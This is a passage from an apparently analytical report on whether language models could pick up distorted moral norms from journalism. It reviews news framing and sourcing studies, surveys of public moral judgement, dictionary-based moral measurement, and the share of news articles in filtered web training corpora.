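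The nine-country data fit the idea that official voices carry a lot of weight in the news, but they can't test indexing, which needs a separate record of what officials were saying. In national politics, government sources outnumbered opposition sources by about two to one on average. Coders found no conflict between sources in 71% of stories, ranging from 50% in Greece to 95% in South Korea. That is less open disagreement than the reputation of the news would suggest, although a story can be about a conflict and still take its account from one person.

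The averages also hide large differences between outlets. On Italian commercial television, 98% of national political sources came from the governing side and 2% from the opposition. The prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, was then the country's dominant media owner. *The societal context of professional practice* (2024) notes that societal conditions explain only a limited part of how journalists work.

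Outlets cite different authorities even when they cover the same event. Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav (2025), in *You're Not Gonna Believe This*, collected about 476,000 articles from the websites of CNN and Fox News and matched those with similar headlines on the same day. CNN cited more experts, expert documents and officials, while Fox News relied more on other news reports, direct evidence such as photographs, and verbatim quotation. A language model labelled the articles with an accuracy score of 0.73 out of 1, so individual labels are often wrong, but the differences between the outlets were systematic. A model trained on news could therefore learn to trust different sources depending on which outlets were in its corpus, if it weighs who is speaking at all.

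### One event in two frames

The same facts from the same sources can also carry different judgements, depending on how a report frames them. In the usual definition, which the political communication scholar Robert Entman gave in 1993, framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of a matter so as to define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement or suggest a remedy. A frame need not do all four.

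In an invented example, an inspector warns a town council that the cables of a footbridge are rusting. The council puts off the repair for two years to save money, then closes the bridge, and children have to walk an extra mile to school. At the next meeting, opposition leader Ann Hale tells council leader Peter Dunn to resign, and he refuses.

A reporter using a conflict frame might write: "Council leader Peter Dunn rejected calls to resign last night as a furious row broke out over the Mill Lane footbridge. Ann Hale accused him of gambling with children's lives. Mr Dunn hit back, calling her attack a cheap stunt."

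With a responsibility frame, the opening might be: "The council postponed repairs to the Mill Lane footbridge for two years after an inspector warned that its cables were rusting. It closed the bridge last week, and children now walk an extra mile to school."

| Entman's function | Conflict frame | Responsibility frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Two politicians are fighting | The town let a bridge become unsafe |
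| Cause | Their rivalry | The decision to postpone the repair |
| Moral judgement | One of them is reckless or the other is an opportunist | The council neglected its duty |
| Remedy | A resignation, or an end to the row | Repair bridges when inspectors say so |

Both versions are accurate. The first uses a lot of moral language but leaves open whether the council did anything wrong. The second contains no accusation, yet most readers would still blame the council. A researcher who counted moral words to find which articles teach a norm would wrongly pick the first.

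Holli Semetko and Patti Valkenburg found that responsibility was the most common of five frames in Dutch newspapers and television news from 1997, ahead of conflict, while a frame built on explicit moral or religious terms came last. Conflict seems to be more prominent in election coverage. Loughborough University's *New analysis reveals 2024 General Election coverage was out of sync* reports that polls, strategy, scandals and campaign mishaps dominated British coverage, with limited discussion of policy. But more policy coverage is not always a sign of better judgement. GB News gave policy more attention largely because it ignored scandals involving Conservative and Reform UK candidates.

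### What a report asserts and what an opinion piece asserts

A newspaper contains at least three kinds of writing about the footbridge, and each commits its author to something different. A news report might include "Ms Hale said the delay was a disgrace", which commits the reporter only to the claim that she said it. In an editorial, which usually has no byline, the newspaper can state as its own view that the delay was a disgrace. A columnist can write the same under her own name, and the newspaper need not agree with her.

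This is the basis of an objection to the points above about sources. Quoting someone does not mean endorsing them, so a newspaper full of quotations from ministers has not adopted the ministers' values. The objection is right as far as it goes, because a reader who can't tell "Hale said it was a disgrace" from "it was a disgrace" has misread the article.

But reporters also say a good deal in their own voices. *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* found that most articles attribute roughly half of their information to sources. In the sample for *FactAppeal*, factual statements without a source were almost twice as common as those with one. Such statements can imply a judgement without stating an opinion. For example, "The council failed to act on the warning" is a factual claim that also criticizes the council. Reporters who write that Dunn "admitted" there was a delay, rather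 than "said" there was one, imply that he had something to hide.

Quotations also have more influence when nobody challenges them. Cardiff University researchers spent ten weeks following coverage before the 2026 elections in Wales, Scotland and England. The university's *Rules on broadcast impartiality need rethinking in an age of multi-party politics* (2026) reports that 49% of the relevant television items about the Welsh parliament had no scrutiny of policy or campaigning, 22% had a little and 29% had a substantial amount. Viewers of the items with no scrutiny heard each party's claims but got no help in judging them. The researchers suggest that broadcasters' duty to balance the parties' perspectives limited how hard they could test those claims.

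Unlike news reports, editorials and columns argue openly about right and wrong. If a model learned norms from a newspaper, these pages would be a likely source, and it would learn the moral views of editors and columnists rather than news values. Researchers who added journalism to a corpus could not distinguish the effects of the two unless they kept reports and opinion pieces separate.

### Gans's enduring values

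Some scholars think ordinary news reports carry moral values as well, and if they are right, the contrast between news values and moral values is too neat. The best-known case is in *Deciding What's News* (1979) by the sociologist Herbert Gans, who studied two American television networks, CBS and NBC, and two magazines, *Newsweek* and *Time*. Gans noticed that stories on quite different subjects took the same things for granted about how people ought to behave. He called these assumptions enduring values and named eight of them:

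- ethnocentrism, or judging other countries by how far they resemble the United States;
- altruistic democracy, the belief that politicians should serve the public interest and not themselves;
- responsible capitalism, in which businesses compete without exploiting workers or customers;
- small-town pastoralism, a fondness for small communities and for nature;
- individualism, or admiration for people who succeed on their own terms against the odds;
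- moderatism, a distrust of excess and extremes;
- social order;
- national leadership, meaning that good leaders are needed to keep that order.

Reporters rarely state these values, but they reveal them by what they treat as needing no explanation. A story about a mayor who gives contracts to his brother doesn't explain why that is bad, and it only makes sense to a reader who already thinks so. As with the minister's bribe, a reader could infer the norm from the coverage, and many would accept it.

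This fits poorly with the hypothesis, which predicts that a model would learn distorted moral norms from journalism. A model that learned from the news that mayors should not enrich their brothers would have learned an ordinary moral norm. At least on corruption, models may be able to learn such norms fairly well from the news.

The match with ordinary morality looks weaker elsewhere. Gans thought the values resembled those of the early twentieth-century American Progressive movement, and that the social order the news defended was largely that of well-off, middle-aged white men. A reporter who treats a noisy protest mainly as a threat to order may be applying a value that the protesters, and perhaps much of the public, would not put first. The list also barely covers private matters, such as how to treat an ageing parent, which are a large part of morality for most people.

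Gans's list also calls for caution, because he inferred it from four national outlets about half a century ago, and another reader might have chosen a different eight values. Ethnocentrism is also hard to apply to other countries' news without redefining it, since Danish reporters presumably don't judge other countries by how much they resemble the United States.

### Journalism's codes of ethics

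Journalists also have written moral rules. Under the code of the US Society of Professional Journalists, they should minimise harm and give people a chance to answer allegations against them. In Britain, the Editors' Code, which the press regulator IPSO enforces, restricts reporting on children and intrusion into grief, and requires newspapers to distinguish comment from fact. These rules are close to everyday morality, since most people would agree that you should hear someone's side before you condemn them.

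Among the stories in which Tiffen and colleagues found conflict between sources, 5% of the Canadian ones quoted only one side, compared with 25% of the British and 87% of the Indian. In Britain, commercial television gave only one side more often than the public broadcaster did (33% against 19%). Not every conflict involves an accusation, so these are not rates of misconduct, but they suggest that whether journalists hear both sides depends heavily on the outlet.

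The codes may also be hard to learn from published articles, because editors mostly follow the duty to minimise harm by leaving things out. When an editor cuts a child's name or decides not to send a reporter to a funeral, the published article shows no sign of a moral decision. Requests for comment are more visible, since reporters often note near the end of an article that someone did not respond.

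## What surveys show about the public's moral values

Premise 2 is that the news departs from public morality, which it could do in three ways. A newspaper might focus mostly on things its readers consider unimportant, such as footballers' affairs. It might imply a moral judgment that most of them reject, for example by treating all gambling as shameful. Or it might give one moral concern, such as respect for authority, more weight than readers do when they judge conduct. A newspaper could match its readers in one way and differ greatly in another, and no single survey covers all three.

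### How surveys ask about morality

Pollsters often name a behaviour and ask whether it is wrong. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, the latest report in an American series that began in 2001, covers 20 behaviours, which people can call morally acceptable or morally wrong. Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* covers 15 and allows a third answer, "not a moral issue". In the World Values Survey, which academics have run in dozens of countries since 1981, people rate actions from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The actions include everyday dishonesty, such as dodging a fare or claiming benefits you aren't entitled to.

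The answer options a survey offers can greatly affect its results. In May 2026, Gallup found that 57% of Americans considered gambling morally acceptable. A year earlier, 29% had told Pew that it was wrong, so about 70% either accepted it or saw no moral issue. Part of the gap reflects a real change, because Gallup's figure fell by between six and nine points over that year. But some people who see no moral issue in buying a lottery ticket probably hesitate to call it "morally acceptable". Researchers comparing a model with the public therefore need to give the model the same answer options as the survey.

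Other questionnaires measure general concerns. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz wrote short portraits of people, such as a woman who wants to be rich, and asked respondents how much each person was like them. The answers produce scores for ten values, including security, power and benevolence. Some respondents say that almost every portrait is like them, so researchers usually subtract each person's average answer to show how that person ranks the values. Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that benevolence ranked at or near the top in most countries and power near the bottom. The prominence of powerful people in the news is weak evidence that news values differ from the public's, since readers can want to know what a minister is doing without wanting power themselves.

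The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on moral foundations theory, which is also the basis for most research on the moral content of texts. According to the theory, people everywhere have a few kinds of moral intuition, which each culture develops differently. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) links each kind to an old problem of survival, such as protecting children (care) or avoiding disease (purity). The original questionnaire has 30 items in two parts. In one part, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is wrong, and in the other they agree or disagree with moral statements.

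Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), partly because the old version worked poorly outside the West. They dropped the relevance questions and split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit). People now rate how well each of 36 statements, six for each foundation, describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). Their score for a foundation is the average of its six ratings. The table paraphrases one statement for each foundation and gives the average scores in three countries.

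| Foundation | A typical statement | Egypt | Nigeria | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Caring for people who have suffered is a virtue | 4.38 | 4.32 | 3.03 |
| Equality | Equal incomes would mean fewer problems for society | 3.56 | 2.90 | 2.27 |
| Proportionality | Harder workers should end up with more money | 4.37 | 4.14 | 3.14 |
| Loyalty | Disloyalty to one's country is upsetting | 4.42 | 4.11 | 2.66 |
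| Authority | Obedience to parents is a virtue | 4.18 | 4.21 | 2.67 |
| Purity | Chastity is a virtue | 4.19 | 3.80 | 2.63 |

About 205 people in each country took part in May 2021. The samples matched national quotas for age, gender and politics but were not random. Comparing values within a country (down a column) is safer than comparing countries (across a row). The Japanese scores are lower on nearly everything, which may only mean that fewer people there chose the top of the scale, and Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing purity scores between countries. Across all 19 countries in that study, care had the highest average in nine and tied for the highest in a tenth. Either equality or purity had the lowest average in every country.

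### What people say is wrong

The widest recent survey of moral judgments is Pew Research Center's *In 25-country survey, Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026). Interviewers asked more than 30,000 people about nine behaviours between January and May 2025. These are the percentages who called each of six behaviours morally unacceptable, or "morally wrong" in the American wording.

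| Behaviour | US | UK | France | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 90 | 81 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Having an abortion | 47 | 20 | 11 | 67 | 86 |
| Homosexuality | 39 | 16 | 12 | 59 | 96 |
| Gambling | 29 | 35 | 32 | 83 | 72 |
| Getting a divorce | 23 | 9 | 6 | 65 | 55 |
| Drinking alcohol | 16 | 10 | 20 | 76 | 56 |

At least half of adults in every country condemned affairs, but there was no such agreement on anything else in the survey. Views can also change quickly. The share of Kenyans who called divorce wrong fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. A model trained mostly on older text could differ from a new survey simply because public opinion has changed.

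These lists also have a selection bias. Pew Research Center says it chose behaviours that are "morally debated in society today" and did not focus on acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as murder and stealing. Pollsters thus favour topics people disagree about, much as journalists favour conflict. Their results can show what people think of abortion, but not how large a part it plays in their moral lives.

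### Morality on an ordinary day

The best evidence on the public's moral values comes from *Morality in Everyday Life* (2014) by the psychologist Wilhelm Hofmann and three colleagues. They messaged 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour, and described any such act in their own words. Participants reported an act in about 29% of some 13,000 replies.

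Care and harm were the most common themes in the study by Hofmann and colleagues, who had to add honesty and self-discipline to the usual moral foundations because participants kept mentioning them. Good and bad acts were about equally common overall, but participants reported more good than bad among the acts they had done or received themselves, and more bad than good among those they had only heard about. This last group includes both news and gossip, which the study can't separate. The participants were also volunteers, so the figures are a guide to daily life but don't strictly measure public morality.

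If people mostly hear about bad conduct, they may underestimate how moral others are. Gallup (2026) asked 1,001 American adults by telephone about the state of moral values in the country. Eighty per cent said it was getting worse and 56% called it poor, the highest figure for "poor" since the series began in 2002. A majority has said "getting worse" every time Gallup has asked. Answers depended partly on politics, with 28% of Republicans saying values were improving, compared with 8% of Democrats.

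*The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), by the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert, argues that people are mistaken to believe morality is declining. They collected surveys from at least 60 countries, some of the American ones dating back to 1949, and found this belief nearly everywhere. They then looked at questions pollsters had repeated over many years about people's own experiences, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before. Those answers had hardly changed. Mastroianni and Gilbert propose that people believe in a decline because they hear more bad than good about strangers, partly through the media, and because bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. This explanation fits their finding that people saw no such decline among those they knew personally. But they did not vary anyone's exposure to news, so the media's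 role is a plausible guess.

A model that tells users people are becoming less honest would agree with most Americans, though that belief is probably false. A comparison of the model's moral values with the public's needs to separate beliefs like this, about how people behave, from views about how they should behave.

### Measuring morality in news text

Researchers can ask people what they think, but they have to infer the moral content of an article, usually by counting words. In 2009 the psychologist Jesse Graham and colleagues published a list of words they had chosen for each moral foundation. Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2020), in *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, relied on ordinary readers instead. They asked 854 Americans, matched to the population by gender and politics, to highlight passages that seemed to involve a given foundation. They then gave each word five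 weights, one for how likely it was to signal each foundation. According to *Moral Association Graph*, the dictionary draws on 2,995 news articles and covers 3,270 words.

Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* reports that, when measured with this dictionary, Breitbart stressed loyalty and authority, while The Huffington Post stressed care and fairness. One would expect this difference between a right-wing and a left-wing outlet.

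Word counts are still a crude measure. *EMONA* (2024) notes that word lists label too many common words as moral and miss meanings that depend on context. In the previous section's footbridge story, a word list would miss the clearer judgement, because it was in the version without moral words. In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) applied the 2009 list to English-language books from 1900 to 2007 and found that the fairness words didn't rise and fall together. When they split these words at random into two halves, one half tended to become rarer as the other became more common (a correlation of −0.82).

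People's own speech is also a poor guide to their values. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) notes that people rarely use explicitly moral language in everyday interactions, and that their use of it doesn't consistently match their moral concerns. So a newspaper could use far more moral words than its readers do and still share their values. The choice of theory matters too. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary on the theory that morality consists of ways to cooperate, and *The extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* reports that it outperformed the earlier dictionaries in most of ten tests.

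A slower method is to have people read articles and mark the moral events in them. *MOKA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used this method on 474 articles from 63 American outlets. For each event, readers recorded who acted, who was affected and which moral foundation was involved. In one sentence the key word was "invalidated", which sounds harmful, but readers coded the event as fairness and care towards same-sex couples because the invalidated law had denied recognition to their marriages.

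The articles contained an average of 11.6 moral events each, even though many news outlets avoid openly moral language. Of the 6,601 moral labels that readers assigned, 51% were for virtues such as care and 49% for vices such as harm. This split is much more even than the three-to-one ratio of bad news to good in the British page leads, but the two studies counted different things. For example, a president issuing a lawful order might count as an instance of the virtue of authority without being good news.

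### Comparing the news with the public

These counts allow a rough comparison of how much weight each moral concern carries. The United States is not among the 19 countries with published scores on the revised questionnaire, so the table uses Ireland and New Zealand as stand-ins. It averages the scores for equality and proportionality to match the older category of fairness.

| Concern | Share of moral labels in US news | Ireland, score from 1 to 5 | New Zealand, score from 1 to 5 |
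|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 51.6% | 4.01 | 3.84 |
| Authority | 23.6% | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Fairness | 14.9% | 3.34 | 3.11 |
| Loyalty | 8.9% | 3.29 | 3.22 |
| Purity | 1.0% | 2.51 | 2.58 |

The order of moral concerns in American news is the same as in Ireland, and differs from New Zealand's only in that fairness and loyalty are swapped. This similarity would be surprising if news values badly distorted the balance of moral concerns, but it is weak evidence that they don't. The news figures are shares of events while the survey figures are average ratings, several of the ratings are close together, and the articles were mostly about politics and public issues. The order in American news also doesn't match the one in Egypt or Nigeria, where people rate purity well above equality.

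There is some evidence that news tilts towards authority. Zhang and colleagues found that authority made up a far higher proportion of moral content in news than in earlier studies of social media, which contained more about fairness. They attribute this to the amount of news about politicians and other rulers, which is consistent with the power elite being a news value. But people who post on social media are not a representative sample of the public. Some of the posts came from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they have behaved badly, which naturally brings up fairness.

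Outlets also differ in which values they emphasize, much as members of the public do. In the American articles, left-leaning outlets gave more space to care and right-leaning ones to authority. Atari and colleagues found that care and equality were associated with left-wing views among their respondents, and the other four foundations with right-wing views. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* adds that conservatives tend to consider all six important. Most likely, outlets cater to their readers' values or readers choose outlets that share theirs. Either way, the news reflects the values of part of the public.

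The difference between the news and the public is much clearer in what each pays attention to. Powerful people featured in 30% of the British page leads, while the moral events in Hofmann's study were mostly small acts that no newspaper would report. This is strong evidence that the news is unrepresentative of moral life, although few readers would want a newspaper filled with such acts.

No study appears to have compared moral judgments in the news with survey respondents' judgments of the same behaviours. One could sample news reports about each of Gallup's 20 behaviours and have readers judge whether each report presents the behaviour as wrong. Coverage of bribery or politicians' affairs would probably match most people's views. Coverage of other subjects might be more permissive, because most American journalists have degrees, and Pew Research Center found that people with less education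 were more likely to object to nearly every behaviour it asked about. But that permissiveness would come from journalists' own moral views, not from news values.

Premise 2 is therefore well supported for attention, poorly supported for the weight of moral concerns, and untested for verdicts. The lack of a test for verdicts matters because a learned norm is a tendency to give them. The claim about models requires a gap in attention to lead to a gap in judgement, and these surveys don't show that happening even in people.

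### When there is no single public view

On some questions, the public has no single view that the news or a model could depart from. In Pew Research Center's survey of Americans, 47% said abortion was morally wrong, 31% said it was not a moral issue and 21% said it was morally acceptable. Gallup found a 55-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

A common way to compare a model's answers with the public's shows the difficulty. Let qₖ be the share of the public that gives answer k, and mₖ the share of the model's answers that are k. The distance between them is

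D = ½ Σₖ |mₖ − qₖ|

D runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. If a model always gives the same answer, D is one minus the share of people who agree with it. On abortion, the smallest distance such a model can achieve is 0.53, by always answering "wrong". On affairs, where 90% of Americans agree, always giving the majority answer produces a distance of 0.10. The model would look five times further from the public on abortion than on affairs, even if its training had not distorted its judgement.

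A fairer test would use questions with a large majority on one side, or check whether adding news to the training data changes a model's position. A developer might also prefer a model that describes the disagreement over abortion without taking a side. This formula would need an extra rule to score such a model, even though describing the disagreement doesn't depart from the public's view in any useful sense.

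### When people do what they condemn

Nine in ten Americans say affairs are wrong. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, about a fifth of men and one in eight women who have ever married say they have had sex with someone else while married. Some of them presumably think they did wrong, while others may have told a pollster that affairs are wrong because it sounded respectable.

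This report defines public morality as what people say, so their conduct doesn't change the 90% figure. But text describes both what people say and what they do. A news story about a minister's affair is evidence that people have affairs and that other people disapprove. A model that inferred norms only from how often people do something would overestimate how acceptable the public finds affairs. News coverage might have the opposite effect, since affairs tend to become news when somebody is scandalised.

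### When the majority is wrong

In November 1969 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed that American soldiers had killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, the year before. A military court convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder in March 1971. In a national poll soon afterwards, nearly four in five Americans disapproved of the verdict. Many of them thought others shared the responsibility, so the poll doesn't show that most Americans approved of the killings. Even so, a model that matched this poll would have opposed the conviction. One that had learned from Hersh's reports might well have supported it, and most people today would prefer that model.

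*Custodians of Conscience* (1998), by the journalism scholars James Ettema and Theodore Glasser, examines how investigative reporting works. Ettema and Glasser argue that the reporters they interviewed were making moral judgements, although the reporters tended to say they left those to the reader. To show that an official did wrong, a reporter has to find a standard, such as a law, a professional guideline or plain decency, and establish that the official violated it. The story can then present the wrongdoing almost as a matter of fact.

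On this account, investigative journalists usually rely on a norm the public already holds and add facts the public didn't know. Hersh didn't need to persuade anyone that soldiers shouldn't shoot children. So when journalism conflicts with a poll, the conflict may be over what happened rather than what is right. However, a breach of a written rule is easier to document than a cruelty that broke no rule, so a reader who learned only from investigations might give rules more weight than most people do.

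### Does the news shape the public's values?

These comparisons all treat the news and the public as separate, but people read the news. If reading it moves their values closer to those in the news, a survey will show a smaller gap between the two than the choice of stories alone would have produced.

Research on agenda-setting suggests that the news changes what people consider important. In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The voters' ranking of the main issues was almost identical to the ranking by news coverage, with a correlation of 0.97. Editors might have been following their readers, so Shanto Iyengar and colleagues later ran an experiment in which they showed people edited television newscasts over several days. Those who saw extra stories about weak national defences came to rate defence as a more important problem.

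Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White ran a larger experiment, published in 2017, with 48 mostly small American news outlets. The outlets agreed to publish stories on a chosen subject in weeks that the researchers picked at random. Social media posts on the subject rose by about a fifth on the first day. The stories had a much smaller effect on opinion, moving the balance of opinion in the posts towards the articles' position by about two percentage points.

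In cultivation research from the 1970s onwards, George Gerbner and colleagues made the broader claim that people who watch a lot of television come to see the world as more violent, and other people as less trustworthy, than light viewers do. Paul Hirsch reanalysed the same American survey data in 1980 and found that the pattern mostly disappeared after he controlled for several background differences at once. He also found that people who watched no television were often more fearful than light viewers. Later reviews found an average correlation of around 0.1 between viewing and such beliefs, which would explain about 1% of the variation between people. Much of the research also concerns drama, and the beliefs studied are mostly about what the world is like.

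Neither body of work shows that news values have become the public's moral values. The news most strongly influences which issues people consider important, so surveys are most likely to understate the gap between what the news and the public pay attention to. This influence also makes agreement between a model and the public harder to interpret, since the priorities of both may come from the same newspapers. Researchers could check this by comparing the model separately with people who follow the news closely and people who avoid it.

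### Should a model match the public?

To call it a fault when a model departs from public morality is to assume that the public is the right standard, and there are good reasons to use it. Someone's values will influence how a model answers, and a representative survey gives a shop assistant's opinion as much weight as an editor's or an engineer's. Outsiders can also check a published survey more easily than a developer's claim that its model has good judgement.

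A moral view can be wrong even if most people hold it. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told pollsters they approved of marriage between black and white people. A model that matched public opinion then would have been wrong by the standards of nearly everyone now, and there is no reason to think current majorities are free of such mistakes.

A developer would also have to decide which public to match. In Germany 5% of adults call homosexuality morally unacceptable, and in Nigeria 96% do. A model that followed each country's majority would give opposite answers in the two countries, and one that followed a world average would differ from the majority in at least one of them.

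Surveys also leave out most of what people ask language models about. A developer can learn from a survey that 27% of Americans found cloning animals acceptable in 2026, but not whether to correct a colleague in private or in front of the team. Questionnaires about general values help only a little here, because caring about other people could lead to either choice.

These objections count against training a model to copy survey results, but they are weaker against using a survey to detect change. For example, if a model trained on extra journalism became much harsher than the public about fare dodging, researchers could use the survey as a fixed baseline for measuring the shift. They would need a separate moral argument to decide whether the harsher view was a mistake.

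## How much journalism models are trained on

Premise 3 is that journalism makes up a large enough part of training text to matter. Most training text comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Few of these pages are labelled as news, so researchers have to decide what counts as journalism before they can measure its share.

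### What counts as a news article

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted the pages of a large web corpus into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats. The "News Article" format covers writing by journalists on current events that a news organisation has published, which is narrower than journalism as a whole. Editorials, profiles, obituaries and long reads count as "Nonfiction Writing", along with essays and memoirs by other professional writers. A newspaper interview counts as a transcript, a press release as organisational news, and an article cut short by a paywall as "Truncated".

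These categories suit the hypothesis fairly well because they partly separate news values from the moral views of editors and columnists. A report of the row over the footbridge would count as a news article, while an editorial calling the delay a disgrace would count as nonfiction writing. But the nonfiction category also includes long investigations and a lot of writing that never appeared in a newspaper, so no single figure gives the share of journalism.

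The corpus has 200 billion tokens, far too many for people to label. Wettig and colleagues had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, label sample pages, and they revised the definitions after reading the results. They then trained a much smaller model to label pages the same way, first on a million pages labelled by a smaller version of Llama, then on 80,000 labelled by the 405B model.

The small model agreed with the large one on 91.8% of pages that neither training stage had used, and on 80.5% in the worst category. These figures cover only the 79% of pages where the large model was at least 75% confident of the format. The large model itself gave the same answer only 97% of the time when the categories and examples came in a different order.

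All these percentages measure agreement between models, not with human readers. They also leave out the fifth of pages that were hardest for the large model to classify, which probably include many borderline cases, such as a long news report that could pass for an essay. A difference of a percentage point between two corpora may therefore mean very little.

### What quality filters do to the news

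News articles made up 9.0% of the corpus's 200 billion tokens. Simple rules had already removed junk and duplicate pages, but developers usually also apply a quality filter, a program that scores pages and keeps those with the highest scores. Wettig and colleagues tried two well-known filters. FineWeb-Edu predicts how educational a language model would rate a page. DCLM-fasttext scores pages by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. With each filter, they kept the highest-scoring pages, which totaled 30 billion tokens, about 15% of the corpus.

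| Share of tokens (%) | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formats* | | | |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Nonfiction writing, including editorials | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Organisational news, including press releases | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| *Topics* | | | |
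| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Crime and law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

Every page has both a format and a topic, so the two halves of the table overlap.

Quality filtering is a further selection step, and it removes news articles at a higher rate than other text. The DCLM-fasttext filter kept about 15% of all tokens but only about 6.5% of those in news articles. Yet the share of text about politics rose by more than half, to 12.4%. News articles made up only 3.9% of the remaining text, so at least 8.5 percentage points of the politics share must have come from other formats, presumably comment sections, blogs and essays.

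The phrase "news-heavy" can therefore mislead, because a corpus can contain a lot of writing about matters in the news but very few news reports. People arguing online about a minister's affair, for example, have usually taken the subject from journalists but reach their own verdicts. So news values could influence which subjects such a corpus covers, even in text that no journalist wrote. But a model that learned a harsh norm from such an argument would have learned it from members of the public, although an unrepresentative group of them.

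The filters also change which kind of journalism remains. Before filtering, the corpus contained more text from news articles than from nonfiction writing. After DCLM-fasttext, it contained nearly three times as much nonfiction as news. If a model picked up moral judgements from the press in this corpus, more of them could well have come from opinion pieces than from reports, although the figures don't show how much of the nonfiction came from newspapers.

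A filter's effect on other kinds of text may matter as much as its effect on news. The "Social Life" topic covers family, friends and relationships, so it is a likely place to find the ordinary conduct that newspapers leave out. FineWeb-Edu cut this topic's share by nearly three quarters and the share of news articles by only a quarter. DCLM-fasttext halved the share of news articles and barely changed that of social life. Two developers could therefore start from the same crawl and end up with quite different balances between public scandal and private life, without either having thought about morality.

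### Mixture weights

Developers can also set the proportions directly. Wettig and colleagues looked for good proportions by training 512 very small models on random mixtures of the formats and using the results to predict which mixture would do best on two tests, one of academic knowledge and one of common sense. The mixture predicted to do best on both tests together had only 3.1% news articles, and the one for common sense alone had 7.0%. They warn that such predictions are noisy and may not hold for larger models, but a developer who cares mainly about test scores has some reason to cut back on news.

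Those 512 models also come closest to the training half of the experiment that would settle the question, because the share of news in their training data varied. They still fall well short, because the shares of all the other formats varied at the same time, the models were too small to give sensible moral judgements, and nobody compared them with a survey of the public.

Sampling weights can also favour news. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the data used to train GPT-3, which included a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. This collection held 19 billion of the 499 billion tokens available, or about 4%, but made up 22% of the text the model saw in training, because OpenAI sampled it out of proportion to its size. *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the BBC and *The Guardian* were among the ten most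 common sites in an earlier version of the collection, according to OpenAI's list. GPT-3 therefore probably saw more news than the size of its sources would suggest. However, GPT-3 is old, and its training mix is a poor guide to that of current models.

### Other corpora

A newer English corpus has a similar share of news. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) describe a system for cleaning Common Crawl and report that news articles made up 4.87% of the result, compared with 12.15% for nonfiction writing and 14.57% for tutorials. They don't say whether these are shares of documents or tokens, and the two could differ if news articles are shorter than average.

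The FLUX figure only weakly confirms the 3.9%, because the two corpora share a filter. FLUX keeps a page if DCLM-fasttext scores it highly or if it resembles the questions in nine standard tests. Neither rule specifically favors routine news reports, such as coverage of a council meeting.

News can make up a much larger share of web text in smaller languages. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, collected 38 million texts in seven South Slavic languages in 2024. News was the largest genre in all seven, with more than 70% of texts in Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin, and 30% to 40% in Croatian and Slovenian. These are shares of texts rather than tokens, and they come from a different classifier with only nine genres, so they aren't directly comparable to the English 9%. Still, the gap is too large for definitions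 to explain all of it. Perhaps small languages still have newspapers but have much less of the other writing found on the English web, such as product pages and hobby blogs.

Much of this news has little to do with morality. Sport was the most common news topic in most of the seven languages, ahead of politics.

Premise 3 is therefore much easier to accept for a model that learns mainly from Macedonian than for one that learns mainly from English. Most large models learn from many languages, and the English text could outweigh what the model learned from Macedonian news. But the difference between languages suggests a fairly easy test. Bosnian and Croatian speakers understand each other easily, and the Bosnian corpus has about twice the share of news as the Croatian one. Researchers could train one model on each corpus and compare both models with surveys in the two countries. It would be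 hard, though, to rule out other national differences in the text as the cause of any gap between the models.

### Why a newspaper can rank high and still be a tiny share

Earlier audits gave the impression that models learn largely from newspapers. The two best-known examined C4, a corpus of about 156 billion tokens that Google made from Common Crawl's April 2019 copy of the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) counted the tokens from each website and found that the largest source was Google's collection of patents, followed by Wikipedia, with several newspapers close behind. In 2023, *The Washington Post* found that half of the ten largest sites were news outlets, and put news and media at about 13% of the corpus.

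*The New York Times* ranked fourth in the Post's list. It supplied around 100 million tokens, which is 0.06% of C4.

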